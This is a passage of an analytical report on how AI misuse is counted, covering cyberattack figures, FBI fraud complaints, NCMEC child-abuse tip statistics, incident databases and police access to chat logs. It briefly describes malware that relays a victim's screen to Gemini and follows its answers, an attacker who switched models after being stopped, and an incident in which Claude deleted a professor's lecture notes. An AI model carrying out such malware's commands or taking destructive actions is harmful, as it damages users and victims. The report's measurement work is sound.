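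The NCSC's finding also seems to conflict with earlier reports. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September.

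Victims may have taken time to discover and report the attacks. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total stays the same, if existing hackers start using AI. For example, if there are 1,000 attacks in each of two months and the share involving AI rises from 20% to 60%, AI-assisted attacks triple from 200 to 600, but the number of victims doesn't change.

Japan's figures do suggest that the total rose, at least there. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

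Detection or willingness to report would have to increase greatly to explain a jump of that size. A break-in at a shared supplier is more likely to distort the figure, because the regulator could receive 200 reports of one attack if 200 customers were affected. Those customers may all have lost data, so the figure could still be a fair measure of harm, but it would overstate the number of attacks. One or two large incidents could also dominate a period as short as sixteen days.

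Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes every breach by unauthorized access, whether or not AI is suspected. It is therefore good evidence that hacking surged, but weak evidence about the cause.

Private companies also report more work. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes security companies following the same trend as the NCSC. Some companies are turning away clients because they lack the staff to deal with more attacks (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*). Kobie found that AI was the usual explanation, but not everyone in the industry agreed. A company can also run short of staff because worried customers call sooner, and companies that sell protection benefit when people believe attacks are rising.

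### How anyone knows that AI was involved

A victim can usually see what an intruder did, but not how the intruder decided to do it. A stolen database, for example, looks the same whether a person or an AI agent copied it. Investigators therefore rely on several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a model | Anthropic's banned accounts | The developer sees only its own models, and may not know what happened to the victim |
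| Tools left on a server | Google's find in November 2026 | Shows that the attacker had the tool, but not which thefts it carried out |
| Malware that contacts a model | PROMPTSPY, which attacks Android phones | Covers only malware that needs AI while it runs |
| The style of the code | The exploit Google reported in May 2026 | Attackers can edit the code, and people can write in the same style |
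| Speed and persistence | Attacks that try many weaknesses in quick succession | Ordinary automated programs are fast too |

PROMPTSPY is an unusually clear case of AI involvement. The malware contains written instructions for Google's Gemini model, sends it a description of what is on the victim's screen, and follows the answer.

Google Threat Intelligence Group had to infer AI use in the May exploit from the code, because it didn't believe the attackers had used Gemini and so had no conversations to read. It still had "high confidence" that they had used AI. The code included long, tutorial-like explanations that a criminal would have little reason to write, and an invented severity rating for the flaw. Both are typical of language models. These signs will become less reliable if attackers start to clean up their code, much as the scam network described earlier removed long dashes from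 its messages. They also don't show whether a model found the flaw or only wrote the exploit after a criminal had found the flaw alone. Google believed AI had helped find it partly because the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models are good at noticing.

Some outside researchers can read attackers' instructions to AI models directly. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, examined such exchanges and described an attacker who gave up on one model and tried a different approach. The developer of that first model could have recorded this as misuse it had stopped.

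Even knowing that AI was involved may not tell investigators much. In IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist said it was safe to assume that every hacker now uses AI in some way and has benefited from it. If so, the label "AI-assisted" is no more informative than noting that the hacker used a search engine. It would apply to a spy who translated an email with a chatbot and to a gang whose agents robbed 40 companies in a day and a half.

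Investigators could instead record whether AI gave advice, wrote the malware or carried out the attack, and what evidence supports that conclusion. An increase in attacks carried out by AI would be much more significant than an increase in AI-assisted attacks in general. Breach totals are useful for measuring harm because victims can count stolen records without knowing how they were stolen. But those totals also depend on how quickly companies fix their software and how much criminals can earn from stolen data, so they can't show on their own how much of the damage is due to AI.

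## Complaint and tip lines: fraud losses and AI-related child abuse reports

People who lose money to a scam usually know how much they lost, so their complaints record harm more directly than a developer's list of banned accounts does. But victims rarely know whether the scammer used AI, so a count of AI-related fraud depends on what they notice and think to mention.

Two American organizations publish counts of this kind. The FBI receives complaints mostly from victims of online crime, while the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives tips mostly from technology companies, which must report suspected child abuse material they find on their services.

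### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has taken complaints since 2000. Its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%.

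Victims describe the crime on a website, and FBI analysts add details such as the type of crime. A complaint is AI-related if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. This includes complaints from victims who heard a cloned voice. It also seems to include complaints from victims who paid into a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if a person wrote every message they received.

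The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,300 in all others. The two groups contain different mixes of crimes, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes a scam twice as profitable.

| | AI-related complaints | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 22,364 | 986,233 |
| Average loss | $39,900 | $20,300 |
| Share about investment fraud | 19% | 7% |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $116,800 |
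| Average loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,000 |

Investment fraud costs victims far more than most online crime, and it makes up a much larger share of AI-related complaints than of other complaints. If the share had been the same in both groups, the average loss in the other complaints would have been about $33,300, so the mix of crimes explains about two-thirds of the gap in average loss. Complaints that mentioned AI also had higher average losses within each category, by 24% for investment fraud and 11% for all other crimes.

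AI may not explain the remaining third either. People who lost a lot of money may write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI. Also, 40% of the AI-related complaints don't appear under any of the listed crimes, so the breakdown is incomplete.

### What victims notice

Some uses of AI are easy to suspect, but the signs can have other causes. In "distress" scams, a caller imitates a relative in trouble, and victims reported losing more than $5 million this way in 2025. A victim who later learns that the relative was safe has good reason to suspect voice cloning, but a skilled impersonator on a bad phone line can fool people too. The FBI also describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the sound, which a poor connection can also cause.

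Victims can't see most of the ways scammers use AI. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), scammers mostly asked ChatGPT for simple help such as translation. In one investment scam, people who joined a WhatsApp group saw half a dozen members discussing their trades. The scammers had produced the whole conversation and used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in a single block. A victim could describe every fake investor to the FBI and have no reason to mention AI.

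The FBI compares the $632 million lost in AI-related investment complaints with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. This is probably true, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the same gap would appear if every victim recognized AI and scammers used it in only a small share of cases.

Differences between age groups raise the same problem. AI came up in 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. Teenagers may be better at recognizing AI. They may also be more exposed to it, since extortion is their most common complaint and offenders can use AI to make fake nude images.

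### Why one year gives no trend

The FBI did not track AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 figure can't be compared with earlier years. Losses from all online crime rose by 26% in 2025, but that total doesn't show how much of the increase involved AI.

A second year of data will help only a little. Victims may mention AI more often in 2026 because they have heard more about deepfake scams in the news. Even long-established categories can swing widely from one year to the next, so a change between two years may not reflect a trend. Extortion complaints from people aged 60 or over more than doubled from 5,396 in 2023 to 12,618 in 2024, then fell 28% to 9,111 the following year.

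### Fraud that nobody reports

Many fraud victims never complain to anyone, as AARP, an organization for older Americans, points out in its coverage of the FBI's figures. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, only about 14% of financial fraud victims said the police had heard about it. Britain's Office for National Statistics has estimated that fewer than one in seven frauds in England and Wales are reported to the police or the national fraud reporting service.

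People with large losses have the most reason to report them. The FBI can alert banks to a fraudulent transfer, and the banks can sometimes freeze the money. Victims in the 2017 survey lost about $1,100 on average, compared with $20,699 per complaint to the FBI in 2025. The figures cover different years and crimes, but a gap that wide suggests the FBI mostly misses small losses.

The true cost of AI-assisted fraud depends on two unknown shares:

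true losses = reported AI-related losses ÷ (share of losses reported × share of those reports that mention AI)

If victims reported half of their losses and always mentioned AI when scammers had used it, the $893 million would imply true losses of about $1.8 billion. If they reported a fifth of their losses and mentioned AI one time in five, it would imply about $22 billion. Both estimates assume that nobody blames AI by mistake. The FBI's figures can't show which is closer to the truth.

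### Money in developers' scam cases

Developers can see scammers using their systems, but their reports do little to fill this gap because they contain almost no reliable figures for money lost.

The romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait" in its February 2026 report attracted Indonesian men with advertisements for a fake dating agency. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where scammers pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". ChatGPT also wrote daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. The total of these values would therefore not show how much the scammers received.

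Currency conversions are also easy to get wrong. OpenAI reproduced a letter telling one victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah and gave the amount as $12,000. At the exchange rates of the time, it was about $1,200.

Another operation in the same report, "False Witness", offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. One of its websites posed as the FBI's complaint center and sent anyone who clicked to file a complaint to a Telegram account impersonating the center. A victim who tried to report a fraud there could be defrauded again and never be counted in the FBI's statistics.

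OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, and it says the full scale of losses is unknown.

| Case | People contacted | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Date Bait" | Perhaps hundreds at a time | Thousands of dollars a day, according to the scammers |
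| "False Witness" | No figure | Thousands of dollars for some victims, according to the scammers |
| Cambodian network | Perhaps hundreds | Thousands of dollars for some victims, according to the scammers; total unknown |
| Dating apps found by Anthropic | At least 25,000 in two weeks | No figure |

Anthropic's figure for the dating apps is much more reliable because its own model sent the messages. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas run on Claude sent about 2.4 million messages. The studio also hired real people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make. Users paid for further messages and matches with coins they bought in the app, but Anthropic doesn't report how much they spent.

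The FBI would receive few complaints about this kind of fraud. If each of the 25,000 people had spent $20, the studio would have taken $500,000 in two weeks, but few people complain to the FBI about losing $20. Many of them may also never have learned that they were talking to a machine. In all of 2025, the FBI recorded 626 AI-related complaints about romance and similar scams, about one for every 40 people these apps reached in those two weeks.

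Investigators could estimate losses more accurately by matching the developer's records with victims' complaints. The developer knows which apps, websites and fake names an operation used, and victims often report the same details along with how much they paid. The estimate would still leave out victims who never complained, but it would link reported losses to known uses of AI.

### What NCMEC counts

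NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and only about 170,000 came from the public. Federal law requires companies to report suspected abuse material once they become aware of it, but they largely decide what information to include. Five companies filed more than three-quarters of all reports, so a change in one company's software can alter the national total.

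NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. At face value, that is a more than 300-fold increase in two years, but the breakdown for 2025 shows that only a small share of that year's reports were of AI-made abuse material.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scans of training data by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
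| Users who altered or otherwise used an abuse file with AI, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to make abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
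| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |

These rows add up to about 1.43 million, so the breakdown leaves out roughly 70,000 reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, which matches the sum of the rows for 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. Most of the 182,000 comes from reports without a text prompt, which makes it hard to tell what the user wanted the AI to do.

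Depending on the definition, then, the number of AI-related reports in 2025 was 1.5 million, 182,000 or 7,000.

### One checkbox with several meanings

The CyberTipline's form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, which the technical documentation says means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. Companies have ticked it for AI-made images, but also for written requests that produced no image, known abuse images that users uploaded to a chatbot, and material in training data.

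In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The story ran under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The newspaper corrected the story a day later to say that the reports included attempts to make such images, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The correction was also wrong, because most of the reports involved neither AI-generated abuse images nor attempts to make them.

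A press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake, citing the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. The bill aimed to keep abuse material out of AI models' training data, as Amazon had been trying to do when it filed the reports.

In January, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed that the reports came from Amazon's scans of data for matches with a database of known abuse images before using it to train models. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

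The same day, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* to replace the checkbox with more specific options. At least 78% of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 had involved no AI-generated abuse material. By February 2025, NCMEC had told Pfefferkorn and her colleagues in an interview that companies used the box in different ways. But when it wrote that autumn about an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports, it didn't explain what they contained.

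Pfefferkorn also pointed out that the figures were unfair to Amazon. They made its AI products look unusually likely to produce abuse images, when in fact the company was screening its training data more thoroughly than the public knew.

NCMEC replied that it had begun modernizing the reporting system to allow more detailed reports, which would take several years. But it argued that better reporting options would be of limited use if companies chose not to fill them in. Amazon's reports had contained neither the files nor the digital fingerprints that would identify them. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them. It had used a separate channel to keep these reports apart from its others.

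Both organizations could have prevented the misunderstanding. Either a box for "found in training data" or one public sentence from Amazon would have made clear to readers what the reports were about.

### A million false alarms

Nearly all of Amazon's matches were wrong, and a better form would not have revealed this. The company had set its scanner to flag even loose matches so that it would not miss anything. When its staff later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports from 2025, they confirmed abuse material in 4,376, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.6%).

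This is the base-rate problem again, on a large scale. Amazon had scanned billions of files, so the false alarms amounted to fewer than one in a thousand files. But abuse material was so rare in the data that there were still about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

The public first thought the 1.1 million reports were about AI-generated images, then about known images of real children, and finally learned that almost none showed abuse. That last correction came only after Amazon's staff had looked at the files.

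Companies have little legal reason to be more selective, because they risk penalties if they fail to report real abuse material. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that false reports can overwhelm investigators.

### Whether AI-related abuse reports rose

The head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon sent very few AI-related reports. After Bloomberg's story ran, Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material, and called this good news.

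NCMEC's full-year figures fit that description less well. Without Amazon AI Services, the 2025 total is still about 400,000 reports. The same Amazon account filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related, other sources filed about 36,000 AI-related reports that year, and their reports grew about elevenfold in 2025. If it counted none of them, the growth was about sixfold. Either would be a large increase, though far smaller than the 22-fold rise in the published totals.

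This doesn't prove Pfefferkorn wrong, because she was writing about AI-generated images and most of these reports concern something else. NCMEC's page gives no earlier figure to compare with the 7,000 reports of users who made or possessed such images. Offenders may have made many more such images in 2025, or more AI companies may have started scanning what their users upload.

Reporting habits can strongly affect the totals, as other categories show. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 law that required companies to report it. NCMEC considers the new figure more realistic than the old one.

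Amazon has improved its scanner and expects far fewer false alarms in 2026. The number of AI-related reports may therefore fall by a million even if offenders make more abuse images than before.

### AI-made files that companies don't label

The checkbox inflated the number of AI-related reports, but companies also failed to label many AI-made files. From January 2023 to December 2025, NCMEC staff categorized more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked just over 11,000, about one for every 14 that NCMEC found. Amazon's reports probably had little effect on this comparison because they arrived without files.

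NCMEC concludes that it identifies AI-generated material at a much higher rate than the companies do. Part of the gap exists because companies could not flag such files on the form until October 2023. Many companies also find abuse material with automatic matching, so they may report an image before anyone has looked at it. NCMEC may also mislabel some files, because realistic AI images are hard to tell from photographs.

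The label matters to police, who need to know whether a picture shows a child they may be able to rescue. An AI-generated image can also have a real victim, for example when a classmate uses a "nudify" app on an ordinary photograph. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse material, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child.

That number is much closer to a measure of harm than any count of reports, although it leaves out children nobody has identified. File counts are a particularly poor guide to the number of victims because offenders share the same files for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material that companies and the public have sent to NCMEC.

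## Incident databases built from news coverage

Two public databases draw on news coverage, so they can include harms that no victim or company reported to the FBI or NCMEC. Editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is automated. Both databases cover accidents and errors as well as misuse, and both depend on what journalists choose to write about.

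### From news story to numbered entry

An AIID entry starts when someone submits a source, usually a news article, through the database's website. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reported that 123 named people had sent in 84% of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, so the reading habits of a fairly small group affect what the database contains.

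An editor then checks whether the event already has an entry. If it does, the article becomes an additional report under the same number. For a new event, the editor applies a test that Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Does the source identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
- Did the system help cause the harm, so that the same thing probably wouldn't have happened without it?
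- Did the event harm someone or something, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The editor gives each accepted event a number, a short description and a date, and names who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The AIID doesn't investigate whether the story is true, so its titles often include words like "reportedly" and "purportedly". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), written by people who run the database, describes some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm as unavoidable.

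The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. An event usually doesn't count if the system's own safeguard worked as designed, so the chikungunya request that Anthropic's filter blocked would probably not qualify.

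### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor starts with a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. About 1,000 of these groups concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest. The software then classifies each article separately and changes a group's label if most of its articles were classified differently. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

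The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AIID files most potential harms as "issues" rather than as numbered incidents.

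The hazard category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is broad. In November 2026, it included Norway's limits on new data centers, a forecast of job losses in Germany, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts. The monitor's automated labels can also contradict the summaries beside them. One entry was labeled a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred, although its summary described AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad, India, that had caused significant financial fraud.

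Duplicates are a bigger problem for counting incidents. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues tested this with a question about American chatbot users and self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the trend, they were left with one distinct case for 2024 and three for 2025.

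| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects cases | Contributors and human editors | Software, mostly language models |
| Potential harm | Near misses count as incidents; other risks are "issues" | Hazards, listed beside incidents |
| Size when Mengesha and colleagues counted | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Main distortion in counts | Bursts when an editor researches a subject | Several entries for one event |

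### How much of the record is misuse

The AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Daniel Atherton, the editor who compiled them, sorted them into ten themes in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The last column below is a rough judgement of what each theme mainly contains.

| Theme | New entries | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Misuse |
| Political influence | 25 | Misuse |
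| Fake sexual images | 12 | Misuse |
| Other fake media, privacy and reputation | 12 | Misuse |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 | Error |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 | Error or accident |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 | Error or disputed use |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Disputed use |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | Mixed |
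| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Mixed |

By this count, about half of the entries (76) are mainly misuse, a third (50) are mainly error, accident or disputed use by an institution, and the rest are mixed. The boundaries are loose because Atherton sorted entries by subject rather than intent. For example, two of the political entries are errors in which chatbots misidentified genuine images from the war in Iran. The mixed chatbot group includes both suicides and violent crimes whose suspects had used ChatGPT.

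The OECD's list appears to contain a smaller share of misuse. Of 17 entries dated November 9 and 10, 2026, five describe people who deliberately used AI to defraud, attack or cheat, including a man who forged documents with ChatGPT for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Another entry describes Claude accidentally deleting a law professor's lecture notes. Two days are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that the monitor's total includes incidents other than misuse.

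Entries also vary widely in size, but each counts once in the total. AIID 1482 covers a $13,000 extortion scam that targeted one man in Washington state with an imitation of his daughter's voice. AIID 1486 covers an investment scam network with 15,500 web domains.

### The Kosovo entries

Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They are numbered 1513 to 1517, 1519 to 1524 and 1529 to 1531. Entry 1518 is also from Kosovo, but Atherton filed it under scams because it is a fake medical advertisement.

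Kosovo had an election in June 2026, and reports of AI-made videos led Atherton to look more closely at the local press. He then collected earlier cases that foreign media had mostly ignored. Six of the 14 entries date from before May 2026, and the oldest is from August 2025. Atherton warns that such clusters "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred" in a country or a period.

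Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) listed 16 political entries, and the next roundup seems to show an increase of more than half. Without the entries from Kosovo, the later count falls to 11. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Atherton had also been searching the Balkan press during the earlier period. At least nine of the 22 consumer scams in the earlier roundup came from Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Kosovo, and some were more than a year old.

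The number of entries also depends partly on how editors choose to divide events. Airport videos of Kosovars abroad who supported the politician Albin Kurti form one entry, and similar videos of Kosovars who opposed him form another. The guide allows editors to record a whole campaign, its parts, or both, provided each is useful to someone searching the database, which makes sense for an archive.

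Editors can also add incidents long after they happen. Of the 148 new entries, only 56 have an incident date between May and July 2026, while 88 are older and four have no date in the roundup. A wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which police allegedly based on a facial recognition match, was added about five years later. A chart of entries by the date they were added therefore tracks the editors' work. A chart by incident date is better, but it will always undercount the most recent months until editors catch up.

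### Which harms reach the press

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, and record it. The record must then get to someone who reports it, the report must reach the database, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small changes at each filter multiply, as they do for the shares in the measurement equation. Suppose, for illustration, that each filter lets through half of the cases that reach it. Of 1,000 harms, about 16 would reach the database. If people became a little more alert at every stage, so that each filter let through 60%, about 47 of the same 1,000 harms would be recorded, roughly three times as many.

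The filters also make a sudden, dramatic event with an English-speaking victim who talks to reporters more likely to be included than slow or widely spread harm. A deepfake of a celebrity that cost one person their savings is newsworthy, but the dating apps that Anthropic found, which may have taken small sums from thousands of people, would probably have stayed out of the news if the company hadn't published the case.

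Journalists' interests also change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that coverage of robot mishaps dropped sharply after 2018 as reporters turned to wider social effects such as predictive policing. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that robots became safer. The number of articles attached to an entry is also a poor measure of public interest, because one contributor often collects most of them and stops when they find nothing new or run out of time.

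### A rising count and a falling share

The OECD's monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about three and a half times as many. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a 2025 figure of about 330 a month. But according to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The number of incidents can rise while their share of AI news falls. Suppose the press covered 6,000 AI events a month in 2022 and 30,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the OECD's figure of about 1,000 a day, and the 2022 figure is invented. Incidents would have fallen from 1.5% of AI news to 1.1% while their number more than tripled.

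The count is evidence that the press now reports many more harmful events involving AI, but the increase could come from more harm or from more reporters covering the subject. The share partly corrects for the growth of AI coverage, but product launches and investment deals also count as AI news, so a year with many new models would lower the share even if fraud stayed the same. Neither figure measures harm per user, because neither accounts for how many people use AI.

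A change of method also weakens the comparison. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries. Unless the relabelling was complete when the averages were calculated, the figures for 2022 and 2025 came from different procedures. The relabelling may also affect the total, which reached about 18,935 entries in November 2026, some 4,400 more than Mengesha and colleagues had counted earlier in the year. At the 2025 pace, adding that many entries would have taken over 13 months.

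*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, divides the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of the coverage and others for a shrinking share. A theme's share can fall even while its number of incidents rises.

The AIID's figures for misuse rise even more steeply. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that entries about malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. That figure comes from a tool that classifies entries with a language model, and its developers had not fully validated it. Atherton told Booth that the general rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The 2022 baseline is also a problem, because Chen and colleagues found that the AIID took in fewer reports that year due to limits on its data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. If the database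 included only half as large a share of cases in 2022 as it did later, and editors never added the missing ones, the eightfold rise in entries would reflect a fourfold rise in cases.

### Why companies rarely respond

The AIID's founders modeled it on aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that others can avoid it. For this to work with AI, companies would have to explain their failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the database, with 4,743 attached reports, and found that companies almost never explain them.

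Editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as responses before the AIID defined a response as a public, official statement from an organization allegedly responsible for building or using the system. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% didn't fit this definition. Many recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done, and others contained a remark that a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and none of those gave specific lessons. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release.

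Misuse makes a response even less likely. The person who deployed the AI is often an anonymous scammer, and people may not know whose model made the fake. In 9.4% of the incidents, neither the developer nor the user was known, and 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton explained that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but not the tool used to create the scam.

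The number of responses may soon rise simply because of how the AIID defines them. Its October 2026 guide counts any concrete action taken because of an incident, including an investigation or a lawsuit. A future study could therefore find far more responses than Richards and colleagues did, even if companies remained just as silent.

### Threat reports that become incidents

Another difficulty arises when developers do choose to publish a case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1580* (2026) covers the two Chinese influence operations that OpenAI exposed in June. One of its three sources is OpenAI's own report, which the database also tags as OpenAI's response to the incident. The database lists the company both as a developer of the AI and among those harmed. It dates the incident June 10, the day OpenAI published the report, although the campaigns had begun earlier.

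News coverage can hide this kind of dependence. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) appeared on the day of OpenAI's report and relayed its findings. A researcher who found the case in a threat report, a news article and an incident database might count three separate confirmations, though all three could rest on what OpenAI saw in accounts on its own service. The other two sources in the AIID entry, a New York Times article and an analysis by the company Alethea, cover foreign involvement in the data center debate more broadly and may add independent evidence.

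Some incident database entries rely on statements by companies. AIID 1395 rests on Anthropic's statement that three Chinese companies had copied Claude's abilities, and AIID 1534 on Google's allegation that a group used Gemini to build phishing sites. The OECD entry *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) relies on a disclosure by the social media platform X. The title describes the whole network as "AI-driven", though X found that 200 of about 200,000 suspected bot accounts used AI-generated content.

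An incident database's count can rise because a developer published more cases, so the two increases are not separate evidence of a trend. The overlap between the database and the developer's reports also makes it harder to estimate unrecorded misuse by comparing lists, a method that works best when the lists are independent.

### Harms that developers don't report

The best defence of these databases is that they cover people whom threat reports miss. No developer's report discussed so far covers the Kosovo videos, and a database built only from international news would have missed many of them. Atherton argues that scams in particular depend on local trust. Scammers imitated the footballer Luka Modrić in Croatia and used a well-known emergency doctor to sell a "miracle" cream in Albania, and an investigator in California may not recognize either of them.

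News stories also cover misuse that nobody has traced to its source, including fakes made with open-weight models. The 12 entries on sexual images from May to July include cases at schools in Australia and the United States. In another case, in Galicia, Spain, two men allegedly made and shared fake images of 22 women. None of the seven areas in Anthropic's September 2026 report covers this kind of abuse.

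The databases can also record losses that developers can't see. The AIID includes a father in Somerset who reportedly lost £140,000 to a cryptocurrency scam promoted with a deepfake, and a pensioner in Ontario who was caught in one worth nearly $1 million. These amounts come from press reports and may be wrong, but they concern identifiable victims.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound on harm because so much goes unreported that even a list with duplicates probably falls short of the true total. That assumption is reasonable for common harms such as deepfake scams, but less reliable for rare events that attract heavy coverage, because a single attack could produce a dozen entries in the OECD's monitor over the following months.

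## Criminal cases and referrals to the police

Court records can supply an identified suspect, a known victim, and evidence that the defence has had a chance to challenge, all of which news stories and threat reports often lack. But a criminal court can usually decide whether someone committed a crime without working out how much an AI model helped.

### How chat logs become evidence

Police can often read a suspect's chatbot conversations on a seized phone or computer. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) reviewed electronic devices, social media and other online activity, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

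Police can also get conversations from the developer with a court order. OpenAI separates requests for account details, such as names and payment records, from requests for content, such as search warrants for what a user typed and what ChatGPT answered. Its figures for late 2025 and those on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page show a steep rise:

| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | Of these, requests that produced data | January–June 2026 |
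|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

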